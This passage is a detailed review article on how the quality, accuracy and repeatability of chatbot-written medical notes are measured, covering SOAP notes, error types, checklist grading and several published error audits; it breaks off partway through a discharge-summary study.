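# Medical notes written by general-purpose chatbots: how quality, accuracy and reproducibility are measured

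## What a medical note records and how a chatbot is asked to write one

A medical note is the written record of one period of a patient's care, such as a clinic visit, a day on a ward or a whole hospital stay. Clinicians have long typed or dictated their notes, or employed human scribes to write them. Many can now ask a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, to write them instead. These chatbots are language models that companies offer for any task. The clinician pastes in a transcript of the consultation, or part of the patient's record, and asks for a note.

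A chatbot's note usually looks competent, so its quality is hard to judge from a quick read. Researchers test whether the note matches the source, whether it omits anything important, whether clinicians find it useful, and whether repeating the request produces the same note. All of these tests depend on some idea of what a note should contain.

### Who reads a note

The next person to read a medical note is often the clinician who wrote it, some weeks later. According to *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, notes refresh memory, set out diagnostic reasoning, inform colleagues, justify charges and help others judge the quality of care. Patients read them too. Since April 2021, US federal rules have given nearly all patients the right to rapid online access to their records, including clinicians' notes.

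Payment also depends on the note. The *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, includes the rule "If it is not documented, it has not been done." The 2021 edition adds that the record should support the codes on the bill. An omission can therefore cost a practice money, and an invented examination can lead to a charge for work that nobody did.

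Investigators also use notes in medico-legal cases, and professional regulators set standards for them. According to *Generative Language Models and Open Notes*, Britain's General Medical Council expects clinicians to make clear, accurate records at the time, including minor concerns and what they did about them.

These readers don't all want the same note. *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* drew on interviews and focus groups with 163 clinicians, nurses, other staff, patients and administrators at six federal health care facilities between 2009 and 2011. The researchers sorted the answers into 11 characteristics of notes and 20 elements that people wanted to find in a good one. Anyone designing a single quality score has to decide how to weigh these against each other.

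### The SOAP format

Studies commonly ask chatbots for a SOAP note, which has four parts: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. Larry Weed came up with the structure about 50 years ago, according to StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference.

The Subjective part records what the patient or someone close to them reports. It opens with the main complaint, including when it began, where it is, how severe it is, and what makes it better or worse. It then covers past illnesses, family history and social history. Medications and allergies may go here or in the Objective part, and the note should give each drug's name, dose, route and frequency.

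The Objective part holds what the clinician measures or observes, including vital signs, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging. StatPearls notes that symptoms and signs are often confused. "Stomach pain" is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective.

In the Assessment, the clinician uses both kinds of evidence to give a diagnosis, or a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with the reasoning behind the order. The Plan covers further tests and the reasons for them, treatment, referrals, and what the clinician told the patient.

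A conversation supplies some of these parts better than others. Patients describe their symptoms aloud, but a doctor may listen to a chest in silence and settle on a diagnosis without explaining why. The transcript then lacks the finding or the reasoning, and a chatbot working from it can only leave a gap or guess.

### Three writing tasks

Reviews of this research often pool tasks that differ a good deal in difficulty.

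- A visit note usually starts from one conversation. The relevant facts are all in a single transcript, and the work consists mostly of sorting them into sections and dropping the small talk.
- A discharge summary starts from the record of a hospital stay, which may run to many days of entries by many people. If one entry starts a drug and a later one stops it, the model has to find both and work out which is current.
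- A handover or one-line summary leaves out nearly everything on purpose. StatPearls gives the example of a 47-year-old woman presenting with abdominal pain. Anyone who counted omissions here as they would in a visit note would fail every good one-liner.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare. The studies covered visit notes, letters and summaries of existing records. The review describes the evidence outside dentistry as mixed, with varied study designs and kinds of input. An error rate measured on one of these tasks is a poor guide to error rates on the others.

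### How clinicians use a chatbot for notes

In the simplest case, the clinician pastes the source into the chat window with a prompt, reads and corrects the draft, copies it into the patient's record and signs it. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) used a one-line prompt: "generate a clinical note in SOAP format for the following". This leaves the length, level of detail and choice of facts to the model. Clinicians can also specify headings or supply a template, so a study's results are specific to the prompt and model it tested.

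Kernberg and colleagues noted that open platforms such as ChatGPT-4 were not recommended for clinical use because of regulatory and privacy concerns. Companies have since built versions for medical work. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace for institutions, in January 2026. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare the same month, adding both connections to medical databases and infrastructure for handling protected health information. An executive quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* said, "These are not new models or even new products."

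In April 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT for Clinicians, free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, it did not connect to health-record systems at launch, so clinicians still had to paste information into the chat. Eligible users can sign an agreement with OpenAI that supports compliance with US health-privacy law. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that they can also save recurring tasks, such as referral letters. OpenAI released the product with HealthBench Professional, a test set whose tasks include documentation.

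For institutions, the pasting step has started to disappear. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT for Healthcare could connect to records held in Epic, a widely used record system. In November, Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, described OpenAI agents that operate record software by clicking and typing, and leave unsigned draft chart notes for the clinician. This complicates evaluation because the source is no longer a known transcript pasted in by a doctor, and an agent searching a chart may miss the relevant page.

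It is unclear how many doctors write notes with a general-purpose chatbot. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 28% of the US physicians surveyed reported using AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. A separate answer option, covering discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, was chosen by 30%. Neither figure separates chatbots from products built only for note-writing.

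### What an AI scribe adds

An AI scribe is a commercial product that drafts a medical note from a recorded consultation. In the process O'Kane and colleagues describe, a microphone captures the speech, speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript with the speakers labeled, a language model drafts the note, the clinician reviews it, and the approved text goes into the record. The language model may be the same one that powers a chatbot. Anthropic, for instance, invites startups to build scribes on Claude.

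Recording and transcription introduce their own errors, which researchers usually measure by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in a correct transcript. Professional human transcribers have a rate of about 6%. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test of ten speech-recognition systems on dictated orthodontic records, in which the best commercial system had a rate of 5.4%. One system in that test changed an instruction to wear a facemask (an orthodontic appliance) for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Software also tends to omit or mistranscribe "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about symptoms. Accuracy falls when there is background noise or several people speak. Studies have also found higher error rates for Black patients than for white patients, and for non-native speakers of English than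 for native speakers.

A study that starts from a clean transcript tests only the writing step. Kernberg and colleagues, for example, used professional transcripts and acknowledged that this removed speech-recognition errors from their results. When a scribe is evaluated, the result depends heavily on what the evaluator compares the note against. If the transcript wrongly has "ten minutes" and the note repeats it, the note matches the transcript but is dangerously wrong about the consultation, and the evaluator can find the error only by checking the audio.

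### Three properties and three kinds of error

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the note. Completeness is the degree to which the note records what matters in the source. Repeatability is how similar a model's outputs are when it gets the same request more than once under the same conditions. Many medical papers, including the one by Kernberg and colleagues, call this last property reproducibility, though strictly that term refers to how similar the outputs are when conditions such as the prompt change.

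Kernberg and colleagues sorted errors into three types, and their examples show how ordinary these can be:

- An omission is a fact in the source that the note should record and does not. One note on a patient with congestive heart failure lacked the results of the heart ultrasound.
- An incorrect fact is one that appears in the note in a wrong form. A note on a patient with pneumonia gave a regular heart rate when the patient's heart was racing.
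- An addition is a statement that the source does not support. One note described a patient as failing to take medication, a subject that never came up in the visit.

Many studies call additions hallucinations, and some also use that word for incorrect facts. The categories can also be hard to tell apart. In one simulated visit, the fetus was smaller than expected, with no figure given, but the chatbot's note said it was three weeks behind. Kernberg and colleagues counted that as an incorrect fact, though another grader could reasonably call the "three weeks" an addition.

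### A worked example

The following consultation is invented. The right-hand column lists the data elements, meaning the checkable facts that a note of this visit should contain.

| Line | Spoken words | Data elements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor: "What brings you in?" | |
| 2 | Patient: "I've had a cough for ten days, and a fever since Monday." | Cough for ten days; fever since Monday |
| 3 | Doctor: "Any chest pain or trouble breathing?" | |
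| 4 | Patient: "No pain, but I get breathless on the stairs." | No chest pain; breathless on stairs |
| 5 | Doctor: "Are you allergic to any medicines?" | |
| 6 | Patient: "Penicillin. It gives me a rash." | Penicillin allergy with rash |
| 7 | Doctor, examining: "Your temperature is 38.4, and I hear crackles at the base of the right lung." | Temperature 38.4 °C; crackles at right lung base |
| 8 | Doctor: "It's probably pneumonia. I'd like a chest X-ray today, and I'll start you on doxycycline, 100 mg twice a day." | Probable pneumonia; chest X-ray today; doxycycline 100 mg twice a day |

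A chatbot might return this note:

> Subjective: Cough for ten days, fever since Monday. Breathless on stairs, no chest pain. Non-smoker.
>
> Objective: Temperature 38.4 °C. Crackles at the base of the left lung.
>
> Assessment: Probable pneumonia.
>
> Plan: Chest X-ray today. Doxycycline 100 mg twice a day.

The note leaves out the penicillin allergy, which is an omission. It places the crackles in the left lung, which is an incorrect fact. "Non-smoker" is an addition, since nobody asked about smoking.

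Recall measures completeness. It is the number of data elements that the note records correctly, divided by the number that it should record. The source has ten, and the note gets eight right, so recall is 8/10, or 80%. Precision measures faithfulness: the number of statements in the note that the source supports, divided by all the statements in the note. The note also contains ten statements, of which the source supports eight, so precision is 80% as well. The two figures match here because the note lost one fact and gained one. They can easily come apart, as in this shorter version:

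> Cough for ten days, fever since Monday. Temperature 38.4 °C. Probable pneumonia. Chest X-ray today, doxycycline 100 mg twice a day.

The source supports all six statements, so precision rises to 100%. But the note omits four of the ten data elements, so recall drops to 60%. A study that counted only additions and incorrect facts would rank this shorter note above the longer one.

Both percentages depend on how the grader counts. If the grader counts drug, dose and frequency as three separate elements, the longer note records ten of twelve, and its recall becomes 83%. If the grader keeps the original count but gives credit for the crackles even though the note puts them on the wrong side, recall is 90%. Neither measure accounts for harm. Omitting the penicillin allergy lowers recall by the same amount as omitting breathlessness on the stairs would, though the next doctor to read the note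 might prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

Repeatability needs a separate measure. A second run of the same prompt could include the allergy, omit the fever and otherwise repeat the first note. Its recall would still be 80%, but a clinician who had learned from the first draft to check for allergies would be checking for the wrong omission.

Researchers measure the quality, accuracy and reproducibility of these notes in several ways. Graders check notes from simulated visits and mark each data element as correct, wrong or missing. Audits count errors across many more notes, but teams define errors differently. Clinicians judge overall quality with rating scales such as the PDQI-9, which covers nine aspects of a note. In blinded comparisons, reviewers assess generated notes and clinicians' own notes without knowing which is which. Automatic scores measure how closely a generated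 note resembles a reference note that a clinician wrote or approved. Some studies use language models instead of people as graders, but the models also make errors. Researchers also repeat the same request to see how much the note changes. Studies of drafts in clinical use track what clinicians edit, what they miss and what harm they report.

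## Checking each fact: ChatGPT-4 on 14 simulated visits

One direct way to test a note is to list every fact it should contain and then look for each one. Kernberg and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University did this with ChatGPT-4. They submitted their paper in November 2023, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since, so the error rates are out of date. The method is still in use, and the study shows which errors it catches and how much the results depend on the list.

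### The visits and the checklist

The team staged 14 clinic visits as part of a project on human scribes. The diagnoses ranged from gastroenteritis and menstrual migraine to diabetic ketoacidosis and colon cancer. Subject experts wrote a storyboard for each visit, and professional actors who had been trained to play patients learned it. After a dry run, the team recorded the visit in a mock exam room, and professional transcribers typed up the audio.

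Team members independently used each visit's transcript and storyboard to pick out the facts that a note should contain. They merged their choices into one checklist per visit and wrote a model note for each. Then they pasted each transcript into ChatGPT-4 with their one-line prompt, repeating the request three times per visit to get 42 notes.

Two raters marked every data element in every note as correct, missing or wrong. The team also counted invented additions, which can't be put on a checklist in advance. The paper doesn't report how often the two raters agreed.

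### What the raters found

All 42 notes were in SOAP format. The average was 23.6 errors per case, and individual visits ranged from 5.7 to 64.7. These figures look like averages over the three notes on each visit, since 5.7 and 64.7 are 17 and 194 divided by three. If so, 23.6 is the average number of errors per note.

Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors, additions 10.5% and incorrect facts 3.2%. That is about 20 omissions, two or three additions and less than one incorrect fact per note.

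The paper does not grade errors by severity, though its examples vary a lot in how serious they are. A note on a patient with a trapped hernia left out what the patient had said about appetite and blood in the vomit. A note on the pneumonia visit left out the doctor's recommendation to admit the patient to hospital. The paper also lists an incorrect fact from the pneumonia visit, where the note put off the decision on admission even though the doctor had recommended admitting the patient immediately. Apparently ChatGPT-4 omitted the recommendation in one run and recorded it incorrectly in another.

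Some of the additions could mislead a later reader. The note on a patient with a breast mass described her weight loss as intentional, although nobody had said it was. Unexplained weight loss can be a sign of cancer, so this could lead a doctor to dismiss a warning sign. A note on polymyalgia rheumatica (an inflammatory condition that causes pain and stiffness around the shoulders and hips) listed laboratory tests and specialist consultations that never came up in the visit.

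Accuracy differed between the parts of the note:

| Part of the note | Median share of elements correct | Range for the middle half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 86.9% | 75.4% to 96.9% |
| Medications, allergies, and past, family and social history | 75.2% | 68.5% to 82.4% |
| Assessment and Plan | 66.9% | 36.4% to 83.5% |
| History of the present illness | 63.8% | 54.2% to 76.8% |

Kernberg and colleagues write that the Objective part was significantly more accurate than each of the others, but the caption to the corresponding figure marks only the difference from the history of the present illness as significant.

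The Objective part probably scored high partly because the team built the checklists largely from transcripts. Most of the findings on them had therefore been spoken aloud, which doesn't always happen in a real examination. Scores varied most for the Assessment and Plan, the part that the next clinician is most likely to act on. In a quarter of the visits, ChatGPT-4 got about 36% or less of those elements right.

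One member of the team also rated the notes on the PDQI-9, which has a maximum score of 45. The mean score was 29.7, and visits ranged from 23.7 to 39.7. Kernberg and colleagues placed that mean closer to "terrible or bad" than to "good or excellent", using benchmark scores from an earlier study of the scale.

### Did the errors repeat?

The three notes on a visit were sometimes very similar in length and sometimes varied by nearly 50%. On average, 53% of a visit's data elements were correct in all three notes, ranging from 22% to 79%. Nearly 30% were correct in only one or two.

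Kernberg and colleagues concluded that the model "is not making the same errors repeatedly", but their figures only partly support this. If they are right, it would be hard for clinicians to predict where to look for errors.

If 53% of elements were correct in every run and about 30% in one or two, then roughly 17% were correct in none. Average accuracy must lie between two limits:

- If each element in the 30% group was correct in just one run of three, average accuracy was 53 + (30 × 1/3) = 63%.
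- If each was correct in two runs, it was 53 + (30 × 2/3) = 73%.

The midpoint is 68%. If errors fell at random, every element would have a 68% chance of being correct in each run, regardless of the other runs. The chance of three correct results would then be 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68, or about 31%, and the chance of three failures would be 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32, or about 3%.

| Runs in which the element was correct | Found in the study | Expected if errors fell at random |
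|---|---|---|
| All three | 53% | 31% |
| One or two | about 30% | 65% |
| None | about 17% | 3% |

Elements were much more likely to be correct in every run, or in none, than expected by chance. The exact accuracy assumed, 68%, makes little difference, because the expected share of elements correct in no run is 5% at an accuracy of 63% and 2% at 73%.

Differences in difficulty between visits cannot fully explain the gap either. In the hardest visit, 22% of elements were correct in all three notes. If errors were random, that would correspond to an accuracy of about 60%, and about 6% of elements would be correct in none of the notes. That percentage would be even lower for easier visits. The actual average was 17%, so ChatGPT-4 kept failing on some of the same elements.

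At the midpoint, 32% of elements failed in a typical note, and 17% failed in all three notes. So about half of the failures in a typical note also occurred in the other two. If errors were random, that share would be about 10%.

A clinician who regenerated the note and merged all three versions would have captured about 83% of the elements at best, along with every addition from all three. Changing the prompt might do more to fix the failures that recur. For example, if a model regularly leaves out symptoms that the patient denies, the clinician can request them in the prompt. The other half of the failures varied from note to note, so the warning about unpredictability holds for them.

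The study's design complicates both interpretations. The team opened a new chat for each visit but made all three requests in that chat. ChatGPT generates each reply from the conversation so far, so the first note could influence the second and third. The model may have copied earlier omissions, which would make errors look more persistent than they are. Repeating the request may also have led it to change the note, as if the user wanted something different, which would exaggerate the variation. The results can't separate these effects, so a clean test of repeatability needs a new chat for every run.

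Some variation would be likely even then, because chatbots choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but Kernberg and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users could not change it.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

The prompt didn't specify the note's length or content, but the raters compared the note with a long list of expected elements. About 21 of the 23.6 errors in a typical note were omissions or incorrect facts. If those represent about a third of the list, the average list had roughly 60 or 70 elements. The team merged several people's choices, so the list was longer than any one member's would have been. Some omissions, such as the hospital admission, were surely dangerous, but others may only mean that the model wrote a shorter note than the team had in mind.

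The checklist also affects the mix of errors recorded. It gives raters 60 or more chances to record an omission, but they record an addition only if they notice something that isn't on the list. In other audits, omissions made up between 54% and 83% of errors, and Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, argue that differences in how reviewers count could explain a gap that large.

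Kernberg and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell as transcripts got longer and as the number of data elements rose, but the evidence for this is thin. In the published paper, both correlations have a P value of .05, which just misses the team's own threshold of less than .05. The preprint, *Quality, Accuracy and Reproducibility of Publicly-Available ChatGPT-4-Generated Documentation* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2023), gave P=0.003 for both. With 14 visits, a P value of .05 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.53, and 0.003 to about −0.73. The published paper does not explain the difference. Longer transcripts also tend to contain more data elements, so the two correlations probably reflect much the same finding.

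The PDQI-9 scores have a separate weakness. They came from a single author, who knew that ChatGPT-4 had written every note.

The biggest gap is that the team did not score any clinician's or scribe's notes on these visits for comparison. The paper still concludes that ChatGPT-4's notes fall short of the standard for clinical use, and its abstract adds that the model is not a safe alternative to documentation by people. Other studies give a rough idea of what a comparison might have found.

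Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, had tested human scribes at the same university. Five experienced scribes each watched videos of three simulated visits in obstetrics and gynecology and wrote notes, which the researchers compared with a model note. The paper gives the scribes' accuracy, the share of the model note's elements that they recorded, as 50% to 76%, but its table of raw counts suggests that the labels for accuracy and precision were swapped. In the Subjective part of the first visit, for instance, one scribe recorded 16 of 50 elements, or 32%, yet the table lists that scribe's accuracy as 73%. With the labels corrected, the scribes recorded 38% to 81% of the elements. Only 17% of the elements that they wrote down appeared in all five scribes' notes.

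Doctors' notes from real hospital work have similar gaps. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside discussions on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and checked the interns' notes against the recordings. A senior clinician picked out 1,230 major points, those whose omission would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The interns recorded 67.6% of them correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", and the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". Individual interns' accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and those with more experience were no more accurate.

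ChatGPT-4's estimated 63% to 73% falls within the range of both groups, but it had a clean transcript of everything said, while the interns took notes during a busy round and the scribes worked from a video. The overlap therefore doesn't mean it was as good as they were. However, its incorrect facts amounted to only about 1% of the elements, against 4.1% of major points for the interns. Treloar and colleagues did not count additions, so we can't tell from their study whether the interns invented less than ChatGPT-4 did.

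Commercial AI scribes later did somewhat better on a similar test. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, five products omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of key elements in simulated visits, and their mean PDQI-9 score was 36. These products had to transcribe the speech as well as write the note. The study also reports an average of 16.4 errors per case, but that figure should be treated with caution because it falls outside its own confidence interval of 9.0 to 11.0.

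### What a checklist adds, and who writes it

A quality score of 29.7 out of 45 gives a developer or a clinician little to act on. With a checklist, they can see which fact is missing, and a researcher can check whether it is missing again in the next run. The checklist also shows raters which facts to look for, which helps because a fluent note can seem complete even when it omits an allergy.

Raters appear to agree more when they grade against a checklist. In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) asked three clinicians to grade 20 computer-generated notes against checklists that another clinician had made from recordings of real consultations. The three clinicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.74 on whether a note contained a checklist item and 0.67 on whether a statement in the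 note was correct.

In an earlier study, clinicians counted errors while listening to the recording, without a checklist. Their agreement on the number of missing items was 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the study with checklists. The two studies used different notes and raters, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models were given a transcript and a note and asked to find problems. The models did little better than chance at spotting omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but they still missed most of the flawed notes. People may be less prone to this weakness. The paper cites a separate test in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

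Checklists take a lot of work to make and can still miss facts. In Savkov and colleagues' pilot, a checklist for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took a clinician about an hour to make. When the three raters listened to the recordings after grading, they changed 3.9% of their verdicts, mostly from incorrect to correct, because the note contained something true that the checklist lacked.

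Two clinicians also don't produce the same list. Savkov and colleagues had a pair of them write checklists for the same ten mock consultations. The second clinician's lists contained 93.7% of the first's items, but the first clinician's lists contained only 78.3% of the second's. Counting only items marked as critical barely changed the lower figure. ChatGPT-4's score of about 68% looks less poor beside the 78% that the first clinician's lists would have scored if graded against the second's.

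Kernberg and colleagues left the choice to their own clinical experts. Researchers could instead use an existing clinician's note as the list, but clinicians' notes are incomplete too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, language models checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and missing facts were the most common kind in the one collection that the paper breaks down by type. A chatbot that recorded one of those missing facts would get no credit for it, and a strict rater might count it as an addition.

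Another option is to ask the people who use the notes. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, several of them from the AI scribe company Abridge, used written feedback from clinicians on about 22,000 real visits in *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025). A language model turned the comments into 25 yes-or-no questions about the Assessment and Plan. These questions predicted clinicians' star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for questions the model wrote without feedback. This approach captures what users care about, but every question has to apply to every visit, such as whether the note gives a follow-up plan for each problem, so none can cover a detail like one patient's penicillin allergy.

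Whoever writes the checklist must also decide how much each item matters. Savkov and colleagues sorted items into critical, non-critical and irrelevant, and their raters agreed less on this than on anything else, with an alpha of 0.52. In one mock consultation about a swollen elbow, the patient had first noticed the problem in the shower. One clinician marked that detail as critical and the other marked it as irrelevant. Kernberg and colleagues did not weight the items in their checklists, so leaving out a patient's appetite counted as one error, the same as leaving out the recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia.

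## Larger error audits and why their rates differ

Kernberg and colleagues examined 42 notes and did not grade how much harm each error could do. Later teams audited more notes, and several graded severity, but their error rates are hard to reconcile. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) report that published hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low end matches a study that calculated its rate per sentence. If the rate had been calculated per note, the same errors would have affected roughly one in three notes.

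### Labeling every sentence

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check notes one sentence at a time. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, which gave 450 notes. Most of the consultations came from PriMock57, a public set of mock primary care visits in which real clinicians talked to actors. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes.

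Two doctors reviewed each note. They checked each of the 12,999 note sentences against the transcript, and labeled a sentence as a hallucination if they found no evidence for it. They also went through the 49,590 transcript sentences, and labeled one as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

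The doctors found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%). They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. There were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84), because omissions were much more common overall.

"Hallucination" covers more in this audit than in some others. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted a relevant fact. Kernberg and colleagues would have called those incorrect facts. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that the transcript didn't support.

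### From sentences to notes

Clinicians sign whole notes, so they need to know how often a note contains an error. The average note had about 29 sentences. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 65% of notes that long would have no hallucinations (0.9853²⁹) and 35% would have at least one. The same calculation works for omissions, using the average transcript length of 110 sentences.

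| Type of error | Share of sentences | Average number per note | Share of notes with at least one, if errors fall independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, any | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.42 | 35% |
| Hallucination, major | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.19 | 17% |
| Omission, any | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 | 98% |
| Omission, major | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 0.64 | 47% |

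The hallucinations were clustered, and 54 of the 191 came from just 25 notes in one experiment with an unsuccessful method. Treating that batch separately lowers the estimated share of notes with at least one hallucination from 35% to about 31%, and any further clustering would lower it more. The share can't exceed 42%, which it would reach only if every hallucination were in a different note.

The omission rate looks small mostly because its denominator includes transcript sentences that no note should record, such as greetings, questions and small talk. Kernberg and colleagues divided by the number of facts they expected in the note, so each omission raises their rate far more. The raw counts also differ, with about four errors per note for Asgari and colleagues and 23.6 for Kernberg and colleagues, although both teams tested versions of GPT-4 on simulated visits. The visits, prompts and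 counting rules were all different, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap.

### What changed with the prompt

Asgari and colleagues used the 18 experiments to compare prompts and ways of organizing the work. In Experiment 3, the prompt was for an "ultra concise" note under a list of headings. In Experiment 8, it was for a SOAP note, with instructions to GPT-4 to include all important negative findings, state whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep any quantities the speakers mentioned. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10, minor omissions from 114 to 74, and major hallucinations from four to one.

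The team made a larger gain with notes in a structured format for a record system. After they revised the prompt several times, major omissions fell from 61 to zero and minor ones from 130 to 54. Total hallucinations fell only from four to three.

In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into a list of small facts and then wrote the note from the list. The notes were much worse than those from Experiment 3, with hallucinations rising from nine to 54 and major omissions from 24 to 47. GPT-4 could not include a fact that was missing from the list, which may explain the extra omissions, though not the extra hallucinations.

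These results suggest that the prompt can account for a good part of an error rate. They are less reliable for predicting future error rates, because the team tested its prompts on the same small set of consultations it used to revise them. There were also very few major hallucinations, so a fall from four to one could easily be due to chance.

The pooled rate of 1.47% doesn't describe any one model or product, because it combines successful prompts with failed ones and apparently includes notes that GPT-4 did not write. Clinicians wrote the notes for Experiment 17, and Experiment 15 tested whether GPT-4 could repair a note that already contained errors. The total reaches 450 notes only if both experiments are included.

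Every author worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product. The paper lists their employment but declares no competing interests.

### Notes written from existing records

Audits of notes written from patient records have mostly counted errors by document or by item, and each team graded severity differently.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 randomly selected visits to the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 summarized the emergency clinician's note for each visit, reducing the median length from about 800 words to 235. The prompt included an instruction to add nothing that wasn't in the note. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary and agreed on more than 90% of their initial verdicts.

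Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. 33% of the summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of those written by the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

Most of the errors could do little harm. A senior emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The mean was 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or higher. In the worst, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the actual diagnosis was a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

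Some errors also came from the way the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes. This sometimes removed clinical information too, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses, including the stroke. Many other hallucinations were follow-up advice that the original note didn't mention, though the advice was often suitable for the patient. When Williams and colleagues excluded both kinds of error, the share of summaries without errors rose from 33% to 47%.

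Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, graded safety as if nobody would edit the note. A handoff note tells the ward team about a patient whom the emergency department is admitting. The team trained an open model, Llama 2, on records and handoff notes from a New York hospital instead of using a general-purpose chatbot, and used fixed rules to copy in data such as laboratory results. Some of the team were at the company Abstractive Health.

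Three emergency physicians, who had also helped prepare the training data, rated generated and physician-written notes for 50 patients. On a safety scale where 1 means a life-threatening risk and 5 means no identified risk, the generated notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' notes 4.50. No rater gave any note a 1. The generated notes received a 2 for overall safety in 11 of 150 ratings, compared with 1 of 150 for the physicians' notes. Missing information and faulty logic caused most of the concern, and the few hallucinations posed little or no risk.

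Hartman and colleagues also report a "rate of incorrectness" of 9.6% for the generated notes and 2.0% for the physicians' notes. These percentages exactly match how far the mean correctness scores fell below the maximum of 5, rather than the share of notes or statements that were wrong. The generated notes averaged 4.52, and (5 − 4.52) / 5 is 9.6%. The same calculation gives 2.0% for the physicians' notes, which averaged 4.90. Raters gave less than full marks for correctness in 35% of ratings of generated notes and 9% of ratings of physicians' notes.

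*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) counted by item, which produces yet another kind of figure. It tested GPT-4o on 30 Dutch discharge letters that a physician had adapted from the records of patients who had died. Thirty-one clinicians from Flanders each reviewed all 30 summaries, answering 33 questions about content, such as whether the admission date was correct, and 61 about layout. The answer was positive for 78% of the content items and 88% of the layout items. Missing information was the most common fault. The medication section had the lowest score and the most hallucinations.

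The questionnaire had no scale for harm, but nearly 70% of the clinicians' overall verdicts were "good" or "very good", even though about a fifth of the content items in the summaries had something wrong.

They often disagreed about which items those were. The median Cohen's kappa between two clinicians was 0.36 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and agreement was weakest on the medication section. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.945, which looks nearly perfect. Deschepper and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two figures to the large number of "yes" answers. Averaging may explain more of it. A standard formula predicts how reliable the average of several raters is from the agreement between two of them. For 31 raters and an agreement of 0.36, it gives (31 × 0.36) / (1 + 30 × 0.36), or 0.946. If the published figure describes the average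 of the whole panel, it is little evidence that a single clinician's verdict is reliable.

Hospital stays are harder to summarize because the source is much larger. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the clinical notes from 52 stays at Imperial College Healthcare hospitals in London, which averaged 15 days. The team used 43 cases to develop the prompt and held back nine for the final test.

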